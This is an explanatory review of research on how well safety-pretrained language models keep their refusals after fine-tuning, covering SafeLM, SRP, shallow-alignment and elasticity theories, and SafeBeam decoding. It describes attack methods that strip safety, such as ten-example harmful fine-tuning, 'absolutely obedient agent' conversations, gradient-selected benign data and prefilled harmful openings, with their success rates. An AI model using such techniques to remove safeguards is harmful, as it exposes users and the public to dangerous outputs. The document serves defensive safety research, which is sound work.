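# How well safety-pretrained language models withstand harmful and benign fine-tuning

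## What is a safety-pretrained model, and how does fine-tuning test it?

A safety-pretrained language model is one whose developers included safety-relevant material in its pretraining data, the text from which it first learns language. Developers usually pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and only afterwards teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Further training tends to weaken safety added this late, and even training on school arithmetic can bring harmful answers back. Researchers who add safety during pretraining hope it will survive further training for longer. They have been testing this since 2023, almost always on models with 8 billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small by commercial standards.

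### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. After each prediction, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions or consistently decline to. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter run with the same objective on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text.

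Instruction tuning then trains the base model on example conversations to behave like an assistant. Safety post-training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, through worked examples, preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) or reinforcement learning. The two often happen in a single run. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) mixed a general chat dataset with two safety datasets, and refusals made up about a tenth of the combined data.

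After the developer finishes the model, someone else may train it further. A company might want a better mathematics tutor, or a person might want to remove the model's refusals. This later fine-tuning tests how durable the model's safety is.

Safety pretraining changes only pretraining or midtraining, so a safety-pretrained model normally still goes through instruction tuning and safety post-training. The natural comparison is with a post-trained baseline, which has ordinary pretraining followed by safety post-training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with two 1.7-billion-parameter models that share their post-training but differ in their pretraining. Such models often differ little right after post-training. Maini and colleagues found that all of their models complied with almost no harmful requests at that stage, and that a gap appeared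 only after they fine-tuned the models again.

"Safety pretraining" refers to three different interventions in a model's pretraining data. Developers can teach the model to refuse harmful requests by adding dialogues in which someone refuses one and articles that explain why the thing requested is wrong, as Maini and colleagues did for SafeLM. They can also label text by its safety or by human preference, so that the model learns which label goes with which kind of writing. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), which inserts a short verdict after every few sentences. Finally, they can remove documents on a subject such as biological weapons so that the model never learns their content. Developers may combine these methods, as SafeLM does with labels and refusals, but each may fail in a different way. A model that knows the recipe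 for a poison but refuses to give it can lose the refusal, whereas a model that never learned the recipe would have to get it from another source.

### Harmless and harmful fine-tuning

Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, with no intent to weaken safety. The standard example is GSM8K, a set of school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). People wrote the problems by hand, each takes between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and the solutions explain the reasoning in words. OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. In a typical one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, so she sells 48 + 24 = 72 clips. Researchers use GSM8K because the task has nothing to do with refusals, so any weakening of refusals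 after training on it is unintended.

Harmful fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Li and colleagues used a set of 330 such pairs called Harmful HEx-PHI. Shang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and replaced a chosen share of GSM8K with unsafe question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset. Their design lets a researcher raise the harmful share from zero and see at what point the model becomes unsafe. It also resembles an attack that hides harmful examples among benign ones.

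Harmful and benign fine-tuning can each happen in two situations. In the first, a provider keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the provider trains and hosts the model. The provider can add its own safety examples to the customer's data (Li and colleagues add about 30), and it can change the template that surrounds each user message when the model answers. In the second situation, the weights are public. Anyone can download them, train on any data with any settings, and run the result however they like, so the original developer can't make either intervention.

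Results from a hosted service may not carry over to open weights. Li and colleagues designed SRP for a hosted service, and report that most of its protection against harmful fine-tuning disappears without the two interventions. Shang and colleagues mixed no safety examples into their GSM8K test of SafeLM, so that test is closer to what someone who downloads open weights would do.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

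Fine-tuning on question-and-answer data uses nearly the same objective as pretraining. The loss is the cross-entropy on the answer tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(aₜ | s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), u for the user's question and aₜ for the answer token at position t. The sum runs over all N answer tokens in the batch. The question's tokens supply context but add nothing to the loss. Training lowers the sum by making the correct answer tokens more probable. A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

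The formula has no term for safety. It treats an answer about Natalia's clips and an answer about making a weapon the same way, and the optimiser adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss. The same weights also produce the model's refusals, so training on arithmetic can disrupt those refusals.

Full fine-tuning lets the optimiser change every weight. For a large model this takes a lot of memory, because the learned change is as big as the model itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The layer then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where α/r is a constant that scales the correction. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. A starts at random values and B starts at zero,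 so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start of training.

SafeLM and Li and colleagues' main models share a 1.7-billion-parameter architecture with a hidden dimension of 2,048. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 4,194,304 weights. With r = 16, B and A each have 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 entries, so the correction has 65,536 trained numbers, about 1.6% as many as the original matrix. Applying it to the four attention matrices in each of the model's 24 layers requires training roughly 6.3 million numbers, equal to 0.37% of the model's parameters.

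LoRA fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even though it adds only a low-rank correction to the weights. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in two ordinary post-trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. The rank limits the form of the change to each matrix but not its size, which also depends on the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the scaling constant α and the length of training.

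### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests to which the model gives an answer judged harmful, so a lower ASR is safer. The rise in ASR is the ASR after fine-tuning minus the ASR before it, in percentage points, so a model that goes from 3% to 15% has a rise of 12 points. The starting ASR also matters, because a model that goes from 40% to 42% has a rise of only 2 points but was already unsafe before fine-tuning.

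The harmful requests come from public benchmarks. Maini and colleagues use HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and TDC (named for the Trojan Detection Challenge competition), as do Shang and colleagues. Li and colleagues use DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful instructions from several categories, to measure the effect of fine-tuning. The requests vary a good deal in severity. One HarmBench item asks for the best tools for scraping email addresses, and another asks for instructions to make a pickup truck emit black smoke.

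The benchmarks also differ in size, so one changed answer affects the overall average more on some than on others. Shang and colleagues average their four percentages with equal weight. Their TDC scores are all multiples of 2, and their AdvBench scores all fit multiples of 1/520, which suggests about 50 requests in TDC and 520 in AdvBench. One changed answer on TDC would then move the average by half a point, about ten times as much as one on AdvBench.

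The simplest way to judge whether an answer is harmful is refusal matching, in which a program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker. Another language model can also read the answer and judge it. Li and colleagues report both measures because small models often behave in ways that neither describes well alone. A small model may neither refuse nor help, and instead produce unrelated or incoherent text. It may lack the skill to write a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse. Or it may apologise and then comply. Shang and colleagues give an example of this last behaviour, in which a half-trained model began with "I'm sorry" and then offered information about popular scraping tools, an answer that refusal matching would have counted as safe.

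The rates of non-refusal and unsafe compliance can differ widely. Li and colleagues attacked a comparison model, trained without SRP's verdicts, by appending an optimised string of tokens to each request. On DirectHarm4, the model failed to refuse 89.93% of the time, but the judge rated only 21.19% of answers as unsafe compliance. On AdvBench, the non-refusal rate was 33.93% and the unsafe compliance rate was slightly higher, at 35.70%, so some of the answers judged unsafe must have contained a refusal.

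Judges also have their own thresholds for what counts as compliance. Li and colleagues told theirs to count vague or very short compliance, and even an expressed willingness to comply.

### Examples, steps and tokens

Researchers measure the amount of fine-tuning in epochs or steps. An epoch is one pass through the data, and a step is one update of the weights. The batch size is the number of examples used in each update. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch of GSM8K at batch size 4, which works out to 1,869 steps for its 7,473 problems. At the same batch size, one epoch of the 330 harmful pairs would take 83 steps.

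The GSM8K training problems and their solutions total about 3.96 million bytes, or some 530 characters per problem and solution. By the common rule of thumb of four characters per token, one epoch is around a million tokens. Li and colleagues pretrained with batches of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 1,048,576 tokens per step, so all of GSM8K is about as much text as one step of that pretraining.

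Their full run of 100 billion tokens took roughly 95,000 such steps. An epoch of GSM8K at batch size 4 is about a hundred-thousandth of that pretraining in tokens and about a fiftieth in steps. Reporting the fraction of tokens therefore makes the fine-tuning look like a much weaker test of the model's safety than reporting the fraction of steps.

### What a durability claim has to state

To say that a model's safety "survives fine-tuning" means little without the data, the amount, the settings, the baseline and the test.

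How much benign fine-tuning weakens a model's safety depends on which examples are used. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 benign examples whose gradients (the directions in which training on them pushes the weights) pointed the same way as those of harmful examples and away from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on these examples raised ASR to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

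*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 epochs of fine-tuning on harmful data, and rose less on mathematics and code. A researcher who stops fine-tuning early may call the same model robust. The fine-tuning settings also include the learning rate, the batch size, the choice between full and low-rank fine-tuning, and any safety examples the provider mixes in.

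Apart from the safety data, the baseline and the safety-pretrained model should be as similar as possible. This is hard to arrange when the models come from different laboratories. For example, Li and colleagues compare SRP with SafeLM, but SafeLM was pretrained on about six times as many tokens as their model, so the difference between the two can't be attributed to the method alone.

The choice of test can matter as much as any of these factors. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter post-trained baseline on GSM8K alone. The resulting model's attack success rate averaged 14.16% on the four benchmarks, with HarmBench's classifier as judge. On 500 BeaverTails questions, with BeaverTails' own moderation model as judge, it was 38.40%.

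## How little fine-tuning undoes safety added only after pretraining, and why?

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most of the refusals that a developer added after pretraining, and fine-tuning on a hundred harmless ones sometimes removes nearly as many. Results like these are the baseline for judging whether safety-pretrained models hold up better. Researchers still disagree about why safety added after pretraining is so fragile, and only some of their explanations imply that moving it into pretraining should help.

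### Ten harmful examples, or one pass through harmless ones

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service. Both chat models had already gone through extensive safety post-training. The researchers trained them for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests from a public collection of attempts to make a model misbehave, each paired with a harmful answer. They tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success for the attacker, so the reported success rates leave out partial compliance.

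The same authors also fine-tuned the models for one epoch on harmless data from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. For Llama, they used the officially recommended settings.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
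| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt.)

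The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. For Llama, all ten examples fit in one batch, so five epochs updated the weights only five times.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also undo safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and, after an obedient opening sentence, carries out innocent requests such as writing something funny about cats. Training on these conversations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after ten epochs, and from 0% to 72.1% for Llama after five. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the conversations. The test requests used the same obedient-agent prompt as the training data, so these rates apply to a model given that prompt, though the prompt alone had no effect on the original models.

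Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but never returned the model to its original safety. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 refusals to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

### A plateau after 100 examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more recent and considerably worse result for harmless data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests. Because this is the Instruct version, the DPO most likely came on top of Meta's own safety training. The resulting model's ASR was 0% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It was 66.96% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca samples and 67.88% after 5,000.

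Fifty times as much data therefore added less than one percentage point. If the DPO test used the same settings as the paper's other full fine-tuning runs (five epochs, batches of 20), training on 100 samples took 25 updates and training on 5,000 took 1,250, so the first 25 updates did almost all of the damage.

Most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety loss also happens early, though its ASR levels off much lower. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained it to turn questions into database queries. Its ASR rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten updates, but was only 14.9% after more than 600. When they trained it on Samsum, a dialogue-summarising dataset, its ASR was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600.

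Given this plateau, 100 examples is only an upper bound on how many it takes to make the model unsafe. Guo and colleagues tested nothing smaller, and the model may have become unsafe after 20. A count also means little without a threshold for "unsafe", such as an ASR above 50%. Comparing two models only at 5,000 examples compares their plateaus but doesn't show which lost its safety sooner. Measuring durability properly requires testing several small amounts of fine-tuning as well as a large one.

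Large amounts bring a further problem, because the model may lose its general abilities too. Guo and colleagues also made a version of Llama 3.1 with 256 extra refusal examples. Its ASR rose to 85.7% after 100 Alpaca samples but was down to 74.8% after 5,000. Meanwhile its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, fell from 66.5% to 52.5% and then to 30.6%. With so much ability gone, the lower ASR needn't mean that any safety had come back. (The plateau also depends on the training method: with LoRA, ASR was still rising between 100 and 5,000 samples.)

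In 2026, 100 Alpaca samples did much more damage than the whole dataset of around 50,000 samples did in 2023. Different models and judges may partly explain this, but Guo and colleagues also used a higher learning rate and much smaller batches. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already found that both changes generally make the loss of safety worse.

The choice of harmless data also matters. In experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, three epochs of fine-tuning on GSM8K raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR only from 1.5% to 3.3%. Shang and colleagues' much smaller post-trained baseline ended with a higher ASR after a single epoch, though they used different benchmarks and a different judge. GSM8K seems to be a fairly mild test, at least for a well-aligned 7-billion-parameter model.

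Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, compared the fine-tuning data with the data that taught the model to refuse, measuring their similarity by a model's internal representations of each. Fine-tuning weakened safety more when the two datasets were similar. A harmless dataset such as GSM8K may therefore affect two models differently because their safety data differ, even if neither model is more durable in general. This is a reason to give the safety-pretrained model and its baseline identical post-training.

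Careful data selection reduces the loss of safety but does not prevent it. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca samples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, and trained on the 100 that matched least. ASR still ended between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random samples. A second ranking method helped even less, and for one of the three models, the samples it ranked safest did more damage than random ones. Since even carefully chosen benign data does this much damage, the safety itself must be easy to disturb.

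### Is safety only a few tokens deep?

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety post-training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When Llama-2-7B-Chat answers the HEx-PHI requests, 96.1% of its answers begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, even a model with no safety training tends to complete the refusal, because people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

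Post-training can therefore achieve a low ASR by making a refusal the likely opening and leaving the rest alone. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ h₃ … | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one, multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has begun. If training pushes the first probability to nearly zero, the product is nearly zero even if the second is close to one. Ordinary training data provide no training signal to lower the second. Human-written refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that the trainer could penalise.

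To check whether real models take this shortcut, Qi, Panda and colleagues fed harmful answers to an aligned model and its base model and compared their next-token predictions at each position. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They also wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer themselves and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The ASR was 42.1% when they supplied five tokens and 51.5% when they supplied ten.

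Fine-tuning on harmful data removes refusals easily because the aligned model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability. The loss and gradient are therefore largest on those tokens, so the first updates change the same token probabilities that the refusal depends on. In a run with 100 harmful examples, Llama's ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

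The suggested mechanism for harmless data is similar. Post-training makes a chat model assign very high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". Responses in task datasets usually start with the answer instead, which again produces large gradients on the first tokens. The resulting updates may also disrupt the refusal openings.

The authors tested the account in two ways. They first changed the fine-tuning loss so that early tokens could move less. For the token at position t, the new loss is

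−(2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [ p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ) ] )

where p is the current model's probability for the token, p₀ is the original aligned model's, σ is the logistic function, and βₜ sets how strongly the loss holds the model in place. As the model raises a token's probability above its original value, the gradient for that token shrinks. Suppose the probability has grown tenfold. With β = 2 the gradient has only 2% of its usual weight, and with β = 0.1 it still has 89%. The experimenters set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, ASR was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. With β = 0.1 everywhere it was 86.2%, so the protection really did come from the first five tokens.

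The same experiment is much less informative on harmless data. The constrained loss reduced ASR after Samsum from 23.4% to 3.2%, but the constrained runs also increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. With the ordinary loss, this gradual increase alone reduced ASR to 3.8% after Samsum but left it at 89.4% after the harmful attack. The damage from Samsum thus seems to come from a few oversized early updates. Large gradients on the opening tokens would explain this, but so would safety being sensitive to any sudden change in the weights.

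In the second test, the authors tried to make safety deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway. Starting this model's answer with five harmful tokens produced an ASR of only 2.8%. The ASR also stayed low after fine-tuning on harmless data, at 2.1% for Samsum and 0.9% for GSM8K, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%. Depth evidently helps, though some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training, but an attacker with harmful data can still remove deep refusals.

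Guo and colleagues add evidence that harmless fine-tuning leaves intact much of what a model learned about refusing. When they began their damaged Llama models' answers with "I'm sorry", the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one trained on about 10,000. After an attack with 100 harmless samples, ten new safety examples brought ASR back to 0%. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts how its last layers turn that recognition into a refusal.

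Their most striking result for the last layers is that copying the last layer's output at the first token of the answer from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost nothing happens between the last layer's output and the choice of token, so the copy should restore most of the preference wherever in the network the damage arose. The recovery with ten examples is better evidence that refusals are suppressed rather than erased.

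### Elasticity, or the pull of the pretraining data

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation, that a fine-tuned model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity, comparing it to a stretched spring returning to its resting length. They argue for it by treating a language model as a program for compressing text.

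A model that predicts text well can also compress it into fewer bits. Arithmetic coding uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. This is the token's contribution to the training loss, in different units. The compression rate (compressed length divided by original length) therefore measures how well a model fits a dataset.

Ji and colleagues then represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible responses, in which each branch has a probability. A model of finite size can only learn the tree down to some depth. If it learns several datasets together, the probability of each branch in the combined tree is an average weighted by size:

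p = (p₁|D₁| + p₂|D₂| + p₃|D₃|) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller alignment data and D₃ is the still smaller fine-tuning data. The ratio |D₁|/|D₂| is k, and |D₃|/|D₂| is l. According to the main theorem, as l grows from zero, the model's fit to D₂ changes about k times as fast as its fit to D₁. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and ten million tokens of alignment data, k is 100,000, so a small amount of fine-tuning would barely affect what the model learned in pretraining but would quickly undo the alignment. In the spring comparison, the size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring, and the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

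The theorem depends on assumptions that real training doesn't meet. It requires the branch probabilities of all three datasets to follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. More seriously, it describes a model that learns all the data together, whereas developers train on the three datasets one after another. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the alignment data, and 90% of its responses to a request complied while none in the alignment data did, a model that learned both together would comply 89.9% of the time before any fine-tuning. Actual aligned models refuse nearly every time because they were trained on the alignment data last.

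The paper's notation is also inconsistent. The theorem uses a normalised rate, defined as a constant minus the compression rate. By that definition a rise means better compression, but the text treats a rise as worse. The factor of k is the same under either reading, but the direction of the change is not, so the evidence for elasticity comes mostly from the experiments.

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards an earlier state than to move it forwards. They fine-tuned Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters on three datasets, saved three checkpoints and collected each checkpoint's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The result could also mean that earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers.

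Another group of researchers looked for an effect they call rebound. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. After the sharp initial drop, the decline slowed. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order. The drop was steeper in larger models (they compared 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed the effect, but only on film reviews.

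These experiments don't show whether the models were returning to their pretraining behaviour or just learning from the new data. Unsafe answers would push any model towards unsafe behaviour, whatever it had learned in pretraining, and the slowdown could just mean that there was little safety left to lose. The reversed film-review test helps somewhat, because it shows the same pattern when the new data are positive. Harmless data would make a cleaner test for safety because they don't push the model in either direction, and a 728-million-token run on such data did not show elasticity.

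Guo and colleagues' results give evidence both for and against elasticity. On StrongReject, another benchmark of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 Instruct refused 44.8% of the requests. Further safety training raised this to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca samples lowered it to 47.0%, close to where it started. On HEx-PHI, however, the ASR was 6.2% for the Instruct model, 0% after the extra safety training and 59.6% after the Alpaca fine-tuning, far worse than at the start. Elasticity could explain this too if fine-tuning also undid Meta's original post-training, but checking that would require the ASR of the Llama 3.1 base model, which has had no post-training. The quick recovery is harder to explain this way, because a model that resists alignment shouldn't become safe again after only ten examples.

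### A few directions in the weights

The third explanation looks at the weights themselves. Subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model, and the difference is everything that alignment changed. For each weight matrix, a standard method called singular value decomposition splits this difference into separate directions and orders them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

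According to *LoX* (2025), most of the safety is in the first few of these directions. A small change along them can therefore remove much of it, even when the fine-tuning data is unrelated to safety. *LoX* moves the weights further along these leading directions, without more training, so that fine-tuning must change them more to undo the safety.

*LoX* also found that increasing the number of alignment examples from 22,500 to 65,600 reduced the loss of safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K. In the rebound experiments, more safe training made safety fall faster and further. These results may not conflict, because the rebound experiments used at most 10,000 safe examples and then fine-tuned on unsafe data, whereas this *LoX* test fine-tuned on arithmetic.

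Guo and colleagues offer a partial check. They compared the Instruct models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with versions trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra refusal examples, after fine-tuning each on 100 harmless samples.

| Model and harmless data | ASR after, no extra refusals | ASR after, 256 extra | ASR after, about 10,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
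| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The versions with 10,000 examples did better than those with 256 in every row, which agrees with *LoX*. But the versions with 256 did worse than the models with no extra refusals, so adding a small amount of safety data may make a model more fragile. Even with 10,000 examples, every model had an ASR of about 60% or more, so the benefit of more data is modest at this scale.

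Guo and colleagues also found the kind of concentration that *LoX* describes, but in a different quantity. They estimated how sharply a model's probability of refusing changes when its weights move slightly in various directions. In their baseline Llama model, the single most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for answering science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the last layer had grown 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This would help explain why fine-tuning damages refusals so much more than knowledge, but the evidence is correlational and comes from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

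### What elasticity predicts for safety pretraining

If Ji and colleagues are right, fine-tuning makes an ordinary model unsafe by returning it to the unsafe behaviour it learned in pretraining. A model that had learned safe behaviour in pretraining would also lose its post-training, but it would return to harmless behaviour. Ji and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they recommend cleaning the pretraining data, though they warn about the cost. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had also suggested selecting pretraining data more strictly, but they didn't expect this to prevent harmful answers completely.

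Continued harmless fine-tuning would test this prediction. A safety-pretrained model's ASR should level off near the ASR of its own base model, and that level should be lower than an ordinary model's. The advantage should also grow with model size and the amount of pretraining, since Ji and colleagues found a stronger pull in both cases. But the safe material has to make up enough of the corpus to matter. On this theory, a few million tokens of refusals among a trillion tokens of ordinary web text would be as easy to undo as today's alignment data, because the dataset would be just as small.

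Another explanation is that safety is fragile because it depends on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, adding more dialogues that open with a refusal to the pretraining data might change very little. Material that affects the whole answer, such as SRP's verdicts after every few sentences, would be more likely to help. The remaining explanation is that fragility depends on how far alignment has moved the weights along a few directions. In that case, enough safety data might work as well after pretraining as during it.

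## How well does pretrained safety survive harmless fine-tuning?

Safety learned in pretraining survives fine-tuning on grade-school math problems better than safety added afterwards, though estimates of how much better vary widely. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on the GSM8K math dataset, its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 23.0%, compared with 38.8% for a similar model with ordinary pretraining. When Shang and colleagues ran their own version, SafeLM's ASR reached 0.80% and their post-trained baseline's reached 14.16%. All of these models have 1.7 billion parameters. Another experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters, but it measured which option a model picks in a multiple-choice scenario, not whether it gives harmful answers.

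### Turning unsafe web pages into training data

SafeLM's pretraining data began as the mixture used to train SmolLM, a family of small open models. That mixture contains educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Maini and colleagues decided to find the unsafe documents and rewrite them, because deleting them would have deprived the model of facts about subjects such as the Holocaust.

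GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of web documents from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5. A document gets a 1 for mild swearing, a 3 for stereotypes or moderate violence, and a 5 for hate speech or instructions for harmful acts. In an example from the scoring prompt, a sentence proposing to overthrow a corrupt government gets a 4.

To score the whole corpus, the researchers ran two cheaper classifiers and kept the higher score for each document. One was the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, given the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini, and the other was a small text classifier they had trained on the sample. Keeping the higher score catches more unsafe documents but also flags more harmless ones. Small models can also be poor at rating safety. Llama 3.1-8B, another model they tried, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because of a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation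 exposure".

Llama 3.1-8B wrote the replacements for documents that scored between 1 and 3. It turned them into podcast scripts, textbook chapters, classroom talks or conversations between a parent and child, mostly for a middle-school audience. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it records a very painful part of the country's history. The rewritten documents, released as SafeWeb, total more than 100 billion tokens.

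Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so the refusals don't all look like conversations with a chatbot. To create the Moral Education data, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct then rewrote the dialogues as articles about ethics in the style of an educational website.

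The model card *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, from the account that released the model (locuslab), lists 600 billion tokens of pretraining. If SafeLM was trained on SafeWeb for one pass, SafeWeb made up about a sixth of its pretraining. If elasticity is real, a share that size should influence a fine-tuned model much more strongly than a few million tokens of refusals would.

Maini and colleagues also added a harmfulness tag, a special token that marks the surrounding text as potentially unsafe. In passages with unsafe scores, they inserted the tag before each word with a probability of 5%, which gave a lower ASR than 3% or 10%. They never put the tag in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so it gives the tag a higher probability when the text so far is harmful. Anyone running the model can use that probability to detect harmful text.

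### Decoding with SafeBeam

SafeBeam uses this detector while the model is writing. It modifies beam search, a standard decoding method that keeps several partial answers at once, extends each of them in several ways, and retains the most probable results. Each step of SafeBeam goes as follows:

1. Extend each of the k partial answers with its N most probable next tokens, which gives kN candidates.
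2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the token after it would be the harmfulness tag.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the k most probable of the remaining candidates.

Four partial answers with five possible tokens each give 20 candidates. SafeBeam discards ten based on their tag probabilities and keeps the four most probable of the remaining ten.

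The filter always discards half of the candidates, regardless of how many are harmful. It therefore lets ten through even if all 20 lead towards a harmful answer, and discards ten needlessly if all 20 are harmless. Step 2 also requires extra computation for every candidate.

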